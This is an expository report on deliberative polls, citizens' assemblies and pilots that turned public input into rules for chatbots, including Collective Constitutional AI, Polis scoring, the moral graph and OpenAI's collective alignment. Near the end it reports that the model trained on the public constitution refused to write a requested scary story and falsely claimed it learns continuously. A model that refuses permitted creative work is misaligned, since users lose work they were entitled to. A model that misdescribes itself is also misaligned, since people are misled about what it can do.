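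America in One Room does not refute this experiment, because the conditions were so different. The Dallas groups were politically mixed and had a moderator and a balanced booklet, which kept the arguments from becoming one-sided. Private questionnaires also reduced the pressure to fit in. The two studies suggest that a group's make-up and rules matter a great deal. An online community of like-minded people resembles the Colorado groups more than the Dallas ones. A citizens' assembly falls in between, because its members are mixed but reach a joint verdict.

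Sunstein's law concerns the direction in which a whole group moves, rather than the distance between parties. On the follow-up's scale, the Dallas sample started to the left of the midpoint in all five policy areas and ended further left in four of them. The changes were large on immigration (4.34 to 3.17) and foreign policy (3.87 to 2.87) and small on health care and the environment. Sunstein would have predicted this, but it would also happen if the arguments on that side were better. The best evidence against a simple group effect is the economy, where the sample moved back towards the middle, from 4.26 to 4.79.

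### Ireland: does a small panel predict the public's verdict?

A developer also wants to know whether people who did not take part would agree with a panel's conclusions. Ireland has come close to testing this, because its governments have put several panels' recommendations to a national vote.

In 2017 an Irish Citizens' Assembly of 99 members of the public, chaired by a judge, considered the country's constitutional ban on almost all abortions. In the final ballots, 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, mostly with a gestational limit. Many commentators thought this far too liberal for the country. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban. The similar figures overstate the agreement, since the referendum asked only whether parliament could legislate on abortion, but the assembly was plainly not out of touch with voters.

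An earlier Irish body, the Convention on the Constitution, had a more mixed record with voters. Two-thirds of its members were ordinary citizens and one-third were politicians. It backed same-sex marriage by a large majority and narrowly backed lowering the minimum age for the president from 35. In referendums in May 2015, 62% of voters approved same-sex marriage, but 73% rejected lowering the presidential age to 21.

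Even if assemblies' recommendations matched every referendum result, that would not show that deliberation improves judgment. Opinion polls also predicted repeal in 2018, so the result could be predicted without deliberation. The referendum was not an independent check either, because the assembly's recommendations influenced the government's proposed legislation and the campaign's arguments. And if deliberation does improve judgment, a panel should sometimes disagree with a public that has not deliberated. A mismatch could mean that panel members saw something voters missed or that somebody misled the panel, and the referendum result does not show which.

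Most people also had opinions on abortion and marriage long before any assembly met, whereas few have a settled view on whether a chatbot should remember their past conversations.

### Model behaviour: four countries on chatbots

In October 2023, Meta held a deliberative poll with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 1,108 controls. Hewitt and colleagues took proposals for DeliberationBench from the American part of this poll. Participants in each country deliberated separately, in that country's language. According to the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, they met by video in 166 small groups moderated by software.

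The table shows the effect of taking part on views of six proposals, as a difference in differences on a 0-to-10 scale. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not told | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use them if the user is told and can see and delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
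| Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | +0.30 | +1.01* | +0.13 | +0.39 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is told | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.70* | −0.30 |
| Let assistants respond in ways that may offend | −0.43 | +0.10 | −0.47 | +0.44 |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | +0.24 | −0.42 | −0.01 | +0.09 |

Participants' views changed most clearly on consent. They became more opposed to chatbots using past conversations without telling the user, with opposition in the United States rising from 36% to 52%. They also became more supportive of the same practice when users know about it and can delete their history. Both shifts occurred in all four countries, and each was statistically significant in three of them.

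Most opinions moved much less. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 items in each country and found significant effects on seven in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. That is 30 of 144 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about seven. Chance would produce about two of the four in the United States, so an isolated American result deserves little weight unless it also appears in other countries.

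The German results need particular caution because participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 items before the event. Five of the eight significant German shifts, including the largest, are on those items, and in all five the gap narrowed. When two samples differ partly by chance, their averages tend to move closer together when measured again, even if nobody deliberates. This does not explain Brazil's shift on past conversations, where participants started more opposed than the controls and moved further from them.

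Support for making chatbots predictable and inoffensive by default did not change significantly in any country, and about two-thirds or more of participants supported it afterwards. Nor did opinions change significantly on whether an assistant may offend, the proposal closest to the case of the woman hiding her marriage from her family. After the discussions, 38% of American participants were in favour and 43% against. Participants may have been thinking of crude jokes rather than honest advice, so a developer should not treat this result as a vote against telling her that she is in the wrong.

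Chang and colleagues point out that an opinion that survives opposing arguments is also a considered judgment. Where opinions did survive, a survey without discussion would have given nearly the same averages, but nobody knows beforehand which opinions will change. Many people who had no opinion also formed one, a change that averages can hide. In Germany, the share answering "don't know" on whether entertainment chatbots should be edgy fell from 19% to 5%.

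In November 2025, Stanford worked with six companies, including Microsoft, Meta and PayPal, on another forum about model behaviour, this one focused on AI agents. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. They also preferred an agent that asks about a user's cultural norms to one that guesses. Conditional answers like these would help someone writing rules for a model, and would be hard to infer from clicks.

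### AI policy: Norway, Colorado and Snohomish County

Other panels have considered how governments should use AI or respond to it. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that ordinary opinion polls on these questions give only a broad indication of how the public would judge different proposals.

Norwegian researchers held two one-day deliberative polls in June and September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They asked whether the state should use AI to help settle refugees, to decide which prisoners get parole and to choose which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work. *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) reports that support rose by 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale, compared with the controls. Parole remained the least popular use, but participants went from slightly against it on average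 (3.6) to slightly in favour (4.5).

These shifts are larger than most of those in Meta's forum, especially given the shorter scale, although they come from only 118 participants and 89 controls. They all went in the same direction, which could mean that people worry less about AI once they understand how a public service would use it, or that the information material or the experts made AI look good. Comparing participants with a control group that received no information cannot separate these explanations.

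In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a national poll on the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI act. The act deals with predictive systems that make decisions about people, so the poll was not about chatbots. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of the companies that develop and deploy these systems. There were 202 participants and 273 controls nationally, and 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado.

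The Colorado sample is small for detecting average shifts in opinion. If individual ratings on a 0-to-10 scale typically change by about 3 points between surveys, as the results of Meta's forum roughly imply, the national poll would detect average shifts of a little over half a point. The Colorado comparison would miss anything much below 1.1 points, and only one shift in Meta's forum was that large.

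In 2026, an assembly of 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends considering how their county government should use AI. They discussed bias, accuracy, transparency, the environmental footprint of data centres, and ways AI could make services more efficient. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus. At least 15 proposals failed, which suggests that members were not approving everything put to them. But the count does not show how many members changed their minds, or whether another 40 residents would have chosen the same 35.

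Developers can learn less from the policy panels than from the forums on model behaviour, because people's views on AI regulation may not show how they want a model to behave. For example, someone may want strict legal duties for companies that use AI to screen tenants but have no view on how a chatbot should answer a question about a quarrel.

### Who accepts the invitation

The recruitment figures give reason to doubt Chang and colleagues' description of their results as generalisable to each country's population. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,000 members of its online panels, which people join voluntarily. A third were interested in the event. Of those the organisers then invited, 39% turned up, and participants made up 9.4% of everyone interviewed.

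The American volunteers were unusually likely to have used a chatbot. Before the event, 60% had used ChatGPT or something similar, while Pew Research Center surveys found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023 and 23% by February 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted their results by age, gender, education and, in the United States, race, but these weights cannot fully correct for an interest in chatbots.

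The Norwegian researchers started with a better sample and could check it against official registers. They drew 24,001 people at random and recruited 207 of them. The recruits resembled the population in income, gender and place of birth, but 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn, and 81% had voted in the last election, compared with 69%. Reweighting by age, gender and county left the findings essentially unchanged, but it did not adjust for education or voting, where the sample was most skewed.

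The controls in Meta's forum had also said that they wanted to take part, so comparing them with participants is a reasonable way to estimate how discussion affects people who are willing to discuss. The comparison is imperfect because 74% of the controls completed the study, against 39% of those invited to deliberate. Self-selection is a bigger problem for Fishkin's claim that a sample's conclusions show what the whole public would think under good conditions. That claim depends on whether people who decline the invitation would respond to the arguments in the same way, and none of these studies observed how those people respond.

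### Wording, briefing and sponsors

The people who write the proposals have a good deal of influence over participants' answers, even after a weekend of deliberation. In Meta's forum, 38% of Brazilian participants agreed after deliberating that informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships", while 64% agreed that users should be able to interact with chatbots in any way they desire within legal bounds, whether or not they are informed. Romantic relationships with chatbots are legal, so the second proposal permits everything the first does, with fewer conditions. The second proposal was also more popular in each of the other three countries, by between 5 and 10 percentage points.

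Briefing writers may have just as much influence, but these polls don't measure it. Advisory committees check the briefings for one-sided claims, and a committee that includes opponents should catch the obvious ones. To find out how much the material matters, organisers would have to give equally balanced booklets by different writers to different groups and compare the results.

Companies have an interest in what participants conclude. Meta chose the four countries for its forum and helped to run it. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) presents the event on Meta's behalf as a way to gather principles for chatbots, and says that Meta published the results for other companies, researchers and governments to use. Participants left with a better opinion of AI. In Spain, the share who thought its impact was positive rose from 66% to 75%. But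 they also became more likely to agree that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data, and the most consistent shift was against using people's conversations without telling them. Meta is an advertising company, so it is unlikely to have steered participants toward that last view.

Sponsors have more influence over the agenda. The proposals covered how chatbots should behave and whether users may have romances with them, but not whether a company should offer artificial companions at all.

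### Confident speakers

In any discussion, some people talk more than others and sound surer of themselves. The software in Meta's forum managed the queue of speakers and nudged participants who had not volunteered to talk. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. These are good signs, but a quiet person who gets a fair turn to speak may still defer to someone who sounds like an expert.

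If that happened often, less advantaged participants would move towards the opinions of more advantaged ones. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn found no strong or regular pattern of this in 21 deliberative polls, nor of group polarisation. Fishkin invented the method, so an independent replication would be valuable. In Meta's forum, other participants could easily have taken experienced chatbot users for experts, but the differences in opinion between users and non-users generally narrowed because both groups moved, which is some evidence against simple deference.

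Other parts of the procedure can favour a majority. In the Norwegian polls, each group chose its two questions for the experts by majority vote, so the experts might never have heard a doubt that only a few members shared.

### An assembly on the pace of AI development

These panels all considered fairly narrow questions. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) want a citizens' assembly to consider how fast companies should develop the most powerful AI systems, which is a much larger question. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Their essay followed a call to slow AI development, made by the head of Anthropic and backed by other industry leaders.

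Landemore and Tang argue that such calls fail because each company fears its rivals and each government fears the other. They compare this to the stag hunt in game theory, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each side, racing ahead is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A company should then slow down only if it is more than 75% sure that the others will. Everyone prefers the shared slowdown, so the obstacle is a lack of confidence that the others will join.

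On this view, the remedy is assurance, which requires a way to verify what companies are doing and a witness all sides believe. Outside evaluators can do some of the verifying, but a rival government has little reason to trust their reports if the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. A separate campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, is trying to bring community assemblies and global deliberation into international talks on AI.

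Critics of deliberative democracy doubt that ordinary citizens can do such work. The American judge Richard Posner called the hope of relying on the public's thoughtful judgment a "pipe dream hardly worth the attention of a serious person". The Dallas results count against the strongest form of this view, since voters there learned about policies and broke with their parties over them. Cristina Lafont's objection is harder to answer on a global scale. Most people who took no part in a national panel may not feel that it represents them, so a few hundred people could hardly expect to speak for eight billion.

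Witnesses also cannot stop a company or government from racing if it values a decisive lead more than a shared slowdown (5 rather than 3 in the example), because it would race even if it were certain that the others would stop. Assembly members could not inspect a data centre themselves, so they would rely on much the same evaluators whom rivals distrust. Recruiting and protecting independent members would be difficult in an authoritarian country such as China, whose government is one of the two that most need convincing. Deliberative polls have shown that discussion can change participants' views, but they have not tested whether a rival government would trust the result.

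## Pilots that turned public input into rules for a language model

Meta's forum on chatbots ended in published results that companies could use or ignore. In a few other pilots, developers used public input to write or revise a model's rules, and in one case they trained a model on the outcome. This requires the extra step of turning thousands of opinions into sentences that a model can apply.

Such exercises are often called alignment assemblies, meaning public-input processes intended to shape how an AI system behaves or is governed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five that the San Francisco organisation ran with partners in 2023. One, with OpenAI, asked Americans which risks of language models worried them most and produced a ranked list. Taiwan's digital ministry asked how government policy should respond to generative AI, and the Creative Commons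 Foundation asked how it should respond to companies training AI on work under its licences. Another collected views on AI and democracy from people connected with the Summit for Democracy. The fifth, with Anthropic, was the only one that led to a trained model.

### Collective Constitutional AI: recruits, statements and votes

Anthropic was already training its Claude models on a constitution that its staff had compiled, partly from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) wrote a second constitution from public input, trained a model on each constitution and compared the two models.

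A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but could not match them by race. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial run without the screen had brought in too much spam. To pass, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The researchers thought this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but the screen required much more than having heard of ChatGPT.

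Participants voted on Polis, an open-source website that Taiwan's government has used to work out rules for Uber, among other things. They saw short statements about how an AI should behave, one at a time, and chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After casting 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on.

The researchers wrote 21 seed statements so that the first voters would have something to vote on. In trials without seed statements, people had been confused and made proposals unrelated to a chatbot's behaviour. Seven of the statements came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Others were meant to provoke disagreement, such as a pair in which one statement put the common good above individual liberty and the other did the reverse.

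Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is about 38 votes each (the paper reports 34), so many people probably stopped soon after reaching the minimum. The researchers then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults, irrelevant proposals and sentences they could not understand. They rewrote some statements instead of removing them.

Most of this was routine, but deciding what is irrelevant can be a judgment about values. The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because their model had no way to report anything. A model that can send email could report illegal activity, and a developer might want the public's opinion on whether it should.

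### How Polis measures agreement

In a simple vote count, a large group would always outvote a small one. Polis tries to prevent this by first identifying the groups. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain the steps in *Polis*.

The software puts the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An "agree" counts as +1, a "disagree" as −1 and a "pass" as 0. Most cells are empty because nobody sees every statement, so the software fills each gap with the statement's average vote. It drops anyone who voted fewer than seven times.

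Each participant now has a long row of numbers. Principal components analysis, a standard technique, finds the two directions along which the rows differ most and uses them to place everyone on a map, where people who vote alike are close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into two to five opinion groups, choosing the number that gives the tightest and best-separated clusters. Anthropic's participants fell into two groups.

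Polis can then give each statement a group-aware consensus score. For every group, it estimates the chance that a member would agree with the statement, and it multiplies these estimates together:

score = product, over all groups, of (agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when a group has not voted, and keep a few early votes from producing an extreme estimate. Suppose 98 members of group A and 18 of group B vote on each of two statements.

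| Statement | A agrees | B agrees | Total agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users when they are at fault | 89 of 98 | 5 of 18 | 94 of 116 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Be respectful | 79 of 98 | 15 of 18 | 94 of 116 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |

Each statement has the support of 81% of voters, but the one that divides the groups scores less than half as much as the other. Passes count among "all votes", so a group that is unsure also lowers a statement's score.

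In *Group Informed Consensus*, the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, presents this method as a protection against the tyranny of the majority and warns that scores can vary a lot depending on how the software draws the groups. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) applied the method to approval votes from the 2007 French presidential election. The centrist François Bayrou, whom 47% of voters approved of, came 11th out of 12, while Dominique Voynet came fourth with 16% approval.

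They also deleted votes at random and found that the ranking became unreliable once fewer than half remained. That threshold may not apply to Anthropic's pilot, where participants filled at most 14% of their matrix. The French ballots listed only 12 or 16 candidates, and the test kept Polis's rule of dropping anyone with fewer than seven votes, so at 14% it had almost nobody left to group. Anthropic's participants cast 38 votes each, which gave the software much more data for grouping them. Huang and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could delete some of the votes and check whether the same statements still rank highest.

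### From 275 statements to 75 principles

The researchers still had to decide how many of the ranked statements to keep. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took statements from the top of the public list until they had 95 there too. They wanted the two documents to be comparable, and worried that their training method might fail on a much longer or shorter one. The last statement included had a score of 0.723. With two groups, that means roughly 85% agreement in each, so neither statement in the example above would have been included.

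Three people then merged similar statements by hand, and the team reworded the merged statements as instructions to a model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own constitution. Readers can compare the two in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*.

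The researchers estimate that the public constitution and Anthropic's share about half their concepts. The public one puts more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It has no close match for Anthropic's principles on avoiding medical advice or being suitable for children. Compared with Anthropic's, more of its principles describe what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

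Huang and colleagues doubt that their seed statements made a material difference. Comparing the lists suggests that they are mostly right. Nine of the 21 seeds appear in the final text, alone or merged with others, which is about the same rate as for statements in general. But five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution, so the researchers themselves supplied some of the final text's overlap with it.

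The selection rule probably mattered more than the seeds. The researchers had marked eight seeds as potentially controversial, and none survives as written. The statement favouring the common good and the one favouring individual liberty both failed because they lacked agreement across the groups. The score is designed to exclude such statements, and a company may well prefer not to take sides. But the constitution therefore offers least help where Americans disagree most, and a participant who cared about one of those questions had no effect on it.

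The remaining principles can be bland. One is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", and others are to choose the one that is "most acceptable" or "most worthwhile". Few people have a reason to vote against such principles, and principles with less opposition score higher.

### What changed in the model

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a language model replaces human annotators for much of their work. It writes two replies to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a given principle. These picks become preference data, and the rest of the training proceeds as it would with human choices. The researchers also trained both models in the experiment on the same human comparisons of helpfulness, and varied only the constitution.

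The table gives the main results. The Elo scores come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the reply they preferred. Claude Instant 1.2, an older Anthropic model, is the zero point.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
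| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

Only the difference in harmlessness is statistically significant, and only just. A gap of 22 points means that people would choose the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", but the text treats a higher score as better.)

The public model did better in all nine categories of a social bias test, including age, race and disability. The test asks questions without the information needed to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility. This is encouraging, but it comes from one model per constitution, and nobody retrained the model without the accessibility principle to see whether the improvement disappeared.

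Although Americans wrote the public model's constitution, its answers to opinion-poll questions were slightly less like those of Americans, by two or three percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. The public model more often declined to give an opinion, probably because participants had asked for impartiality. People may want a chatbot to behave differently from how they would, so matching the public's opinions is a poor test of whether a model follows the public's wishes.

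The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls the exercise a success because the model was less biased and no less capable. A constitution written without public input could also have produced these good properties. The relevant test here is whether the model does what the participants wanted, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of this.

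### Did the participants deliberate?

Polis's developers describe it as a way to scale up deliberation. To reach a considered judgment as defined earlier, participants need relevant information, time and exposure to opposing reasons. According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), theorists of deliberative democracy also expect participants to exchange reasons and justify their positions.

Anthropic's participants were given short instructions and a list of frequently asked questions, but no examples of how a model might behave under different principles. They could take as long as they liked, but nothing encouraged them to return to a question. They saw other people's positions and could add a statement if they thought one was missing. But Polis doesn't allow replies, and its 140-character limit leaves little room for reasons. Someone who disagreed with "The AI should be obedient to the user"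 could vote against it without learning why anyone supported it.

By these standards the exercise was a survey of stated preferences, not deliberation. Respondents wrote most of the questions, which is an advantage over Meta's forum. The exercise also compares well with votes on a forum such as r/AmItheAsshole, because the organisers sought a representative sample and told people their answers would shape an AI. Huang and colleagues themselves suggest that letting participants deliberate could produce "a more reflective public voice".

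Connor (2026), an anthropologist, makes a harsher criticism in *Computing consensus*, arguing that Polis turns consensus from something people achieve by talking into a pattern that software finds in their votes. Connor calls the results "illusions of consensus". A Dutch civic association dropped Polis after one trial because its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, could see no connection between the statements the software identified as common ground. He believes people can reach consensus only through face-to-face discussion.

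This objection seems too strong if "consensus" only means that most people in each group agree, which the votes show. It is stronger when a developer treats that agreement as a collective decision. Participants in the Anthropic exercise approved 75 principles one at a time, and no one asked them whether they would accept the whole list or which principle should take priority when two conflict.

Leaving out replies has a practical defence. Small and colleagues say that Polis discourages trolling, and participants can't quarrel if they can't reply to one another. That may suit a government that wants a quick map of opinion, but it removes the part of the process most likely to produce considered judgments.

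### Collecting reasons: the moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect what Polis leaves out. They object that an upvote on "The AI should be fun" does not show what the voter cares about, or whether two people who agree with it care about the same thing. Some of their examples are unfair to the Anthropic exercise. For instance, they list "The AI should not give advice" among the values it surfaced, although that statement had too little support to be included. They also object to averaging because, they argue, people's values improve as they learn, so a method that looks for the middle will miss those who have learned most.

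Their experiment, which OpenAI helped to fund, involved 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. In these questions, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on January 6.

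A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a good reply should take into account. If the participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect or when the participant had acted on it. It might also ask about someone they admired. It continued until it could write a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of things a person pays attention to when choosing by that value. A participant who began with "Abortion is murder" could end up with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience to talk to. The interview produced a card for 97% of participants.

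Klingefjord and colleagues then linked the cards. They call one value wiser than another, in a given context, if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what really mattered about the old one, or balance it against something else. GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another in this way. Each participant read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the link went into the "moral graph".

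The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links. To find the best value for each context, the researchers used PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. If some participants judge value A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the first judgment also raises D's score. The links rarely contradicted each other, and only one small loop led from a value through "wiser" links back to itself.

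About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, even if others judged a different value wiser. Roughly 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. The researchers also ran two Polis exercises with similar samples, and the moral graph did better on every question they compared. The interview may partly explain this, since people tend to enjoy being asked about themselves.

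The boldest claim is that the method finds expertise without anyone having to define it. The researchers identified 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. Their most common value, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. The result fits the claim, but it concerns one value on one topic, and only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%) had produced that value.

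The stories are the method's weakest point because GPT-4 was told to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants therefore read a case for moving from A to B but none for staying with A. A skilled writer could probably make the opposite move look wise too. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. They could measure the stories' influence by writing them in both directions, showing each version to half the participants, and counting how often the majority sides with the story it read.

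When participants saw cards from all three questions, they judged cards from the other two suitable for their own question about as often (38.3%) as cards written for it (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. It could equally mean that many cards are general enough to fit anything, a criticism they themselves make of short principles.

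As deliberation, the moral graph improves on Polis in some respects, because participants have to explain themselves and they read at least one argument for changing their mind. But a language model writes both the questions and the arguments, and participants took a median of 15 minutes, less than one session of a deliberative poll. The experiment shows that ordinary people can produce a detailed specification and accept it as fair. It does not show that a chatbot following the specification would behave better, because the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph.

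### OpenAI asks the public about its Model Spec

OpenAI started with existing rules, its Model Spec, and wanted to know where the public disagreed with them. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilots the company had run with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, reports a larger effort.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ, and gave reasons. The researchers did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Ranking replies has an advantage over voting on principles, because participants could see the behaviour they were choosing.

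OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and found that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would score 50%. The company also concedes that the ranking model had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the document, and a different model could change the result.

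OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the text and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automatic method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on an indirect hint of suicidal intent. But the second approach wouldn't work with a million participants, because no researcher could read all their responses.

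OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some accepted changes only clarified wording that already meant what participants wanted, while others would have altered a principle. The company says it is less likely to accept changes to rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's order of authority.

OpenAI's explanation for holding back on larger changes is partly reasonable. Participants judged single conversations, so they could approve of one piece of political persuasion without considering what happens when a chatbot can target millions of voters, or approve of erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional dependence. But OpenAI could have presented these risks to participants through a briefing and an expert panel. Instead, it had its own staff weigh them, and it did not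 ask participants afterwards whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI acknowledges this lack of follow-up and says that deeper methods with more time for deliberation are needed.

The exercise let the public object, but OpenAI decided which objections to accept. That is still more than most developers have offered. In 2026 OpenAI continued to list collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it was investing in.

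### A few dozen sentences and millions of conversations

Even if the public could vote on every word of a constitution, a model would still have to apply it. In the case of the woman who hid her marriage from her family, the choice is between reply A (her husband has reason to feel hurt) and reply B (she has done nothing wrong). Under the public constitution, the response should be as "close to the truth as possible", which seems to favour A, but it should also be the one "least likely to judge and condemn users", which seems to favour B. Participants agreed with both principles, and nobody asked them which should take priority.

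Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model. The outcome depends partly on how often each principle comes up in training. At least eight of the 75 principles concern truth or accuracy, while one concerns creativity. If training uses each principle equally often, truth gets at least eight times as much weight as creativity. No participant voted for that ratio, which results from how many differently worded statements about truth people submitted and which of them the researchers merged.

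Several of the public model's replies show what can go wrong. It refused to write a very scary story about death, in line with a principle that favours the "least scary" response. Participants may have been thinking of a chatbot that frightens people, and probably not of users who want a ghost story. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model misleadingly answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to be continuously learning. One principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement", and the model seems to have followed it over all those about truth. The version with Anthropic's constitution wrote the story and correctly said that it did not learn from conversations. It did worse when asked whether the moon landing was faked, declining to take a view while the public model explained the evidence.

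Anthropic's principles were not always easier to apply. Klingefjord and colleagues asked Claude 2.1 to pick the most relevant principle at each turn of a conversation in which an exhausted parent says that their son hates taking his Ritalin. For the parent's last message, it chose one about supporting "life, liberty, and personal security", which gives no guidance on comforting a parent or dealing with the boy's school.

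These examples come from 2023 models, and a more capable model would probably recognise that a request for a scary story is an exception. But it would still need discretion, because even careful readers can apply some rules in different ways. OpenAI's example is a rule that the model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". The more sensibly a model fills such gaps, the more its behaviour depends on whatever taught it to be sensible, including the preference data in its earlier training. A public constitution may therefore have less influence than its length suggests.

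Developers can narrow the gap by writing longer rules, adding worked cases or attaching each value to a context, as the moral graph does, but new situations still require interpretation. A more direct check would be to show the trained model's replies to the people who supplied the principles and ask whether this is what they had in mind. In the Anthropic exercise, the researchers recruited separate paid raters to compare the two models, so the people who wrote the public constitution never judged the chatbot it produced.

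## Audits comparing what engagement selects with what users say they value

Researchers who study social media have shown people what a system selected for them and asked whether they wanted it, which nobody did in the Anthropic exercise. Feeds suit this test because engagement largely determines their ranking. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of behaviour, such as whether the user would reply to a post, share it or linger on it for at least two minutes. If engagement is a good guide to what people want, users should prefer the posts such an algorithm picks. The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues shows how engagement could be a poor guide.

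### The same user rates both feeds

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their personalised feed while hiding the page from them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user how angry each tweet's author was, how the tweet made the user feel and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

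People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking, and comparison with the chronological feed accounts for this. But users might still prefer the angriest posts from the accounts they follow, so the researchers also asked them what they wanted.

The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary). By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The "out-group" is the other political side.

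| What users rated | Engagement feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Author's animosity towards their out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

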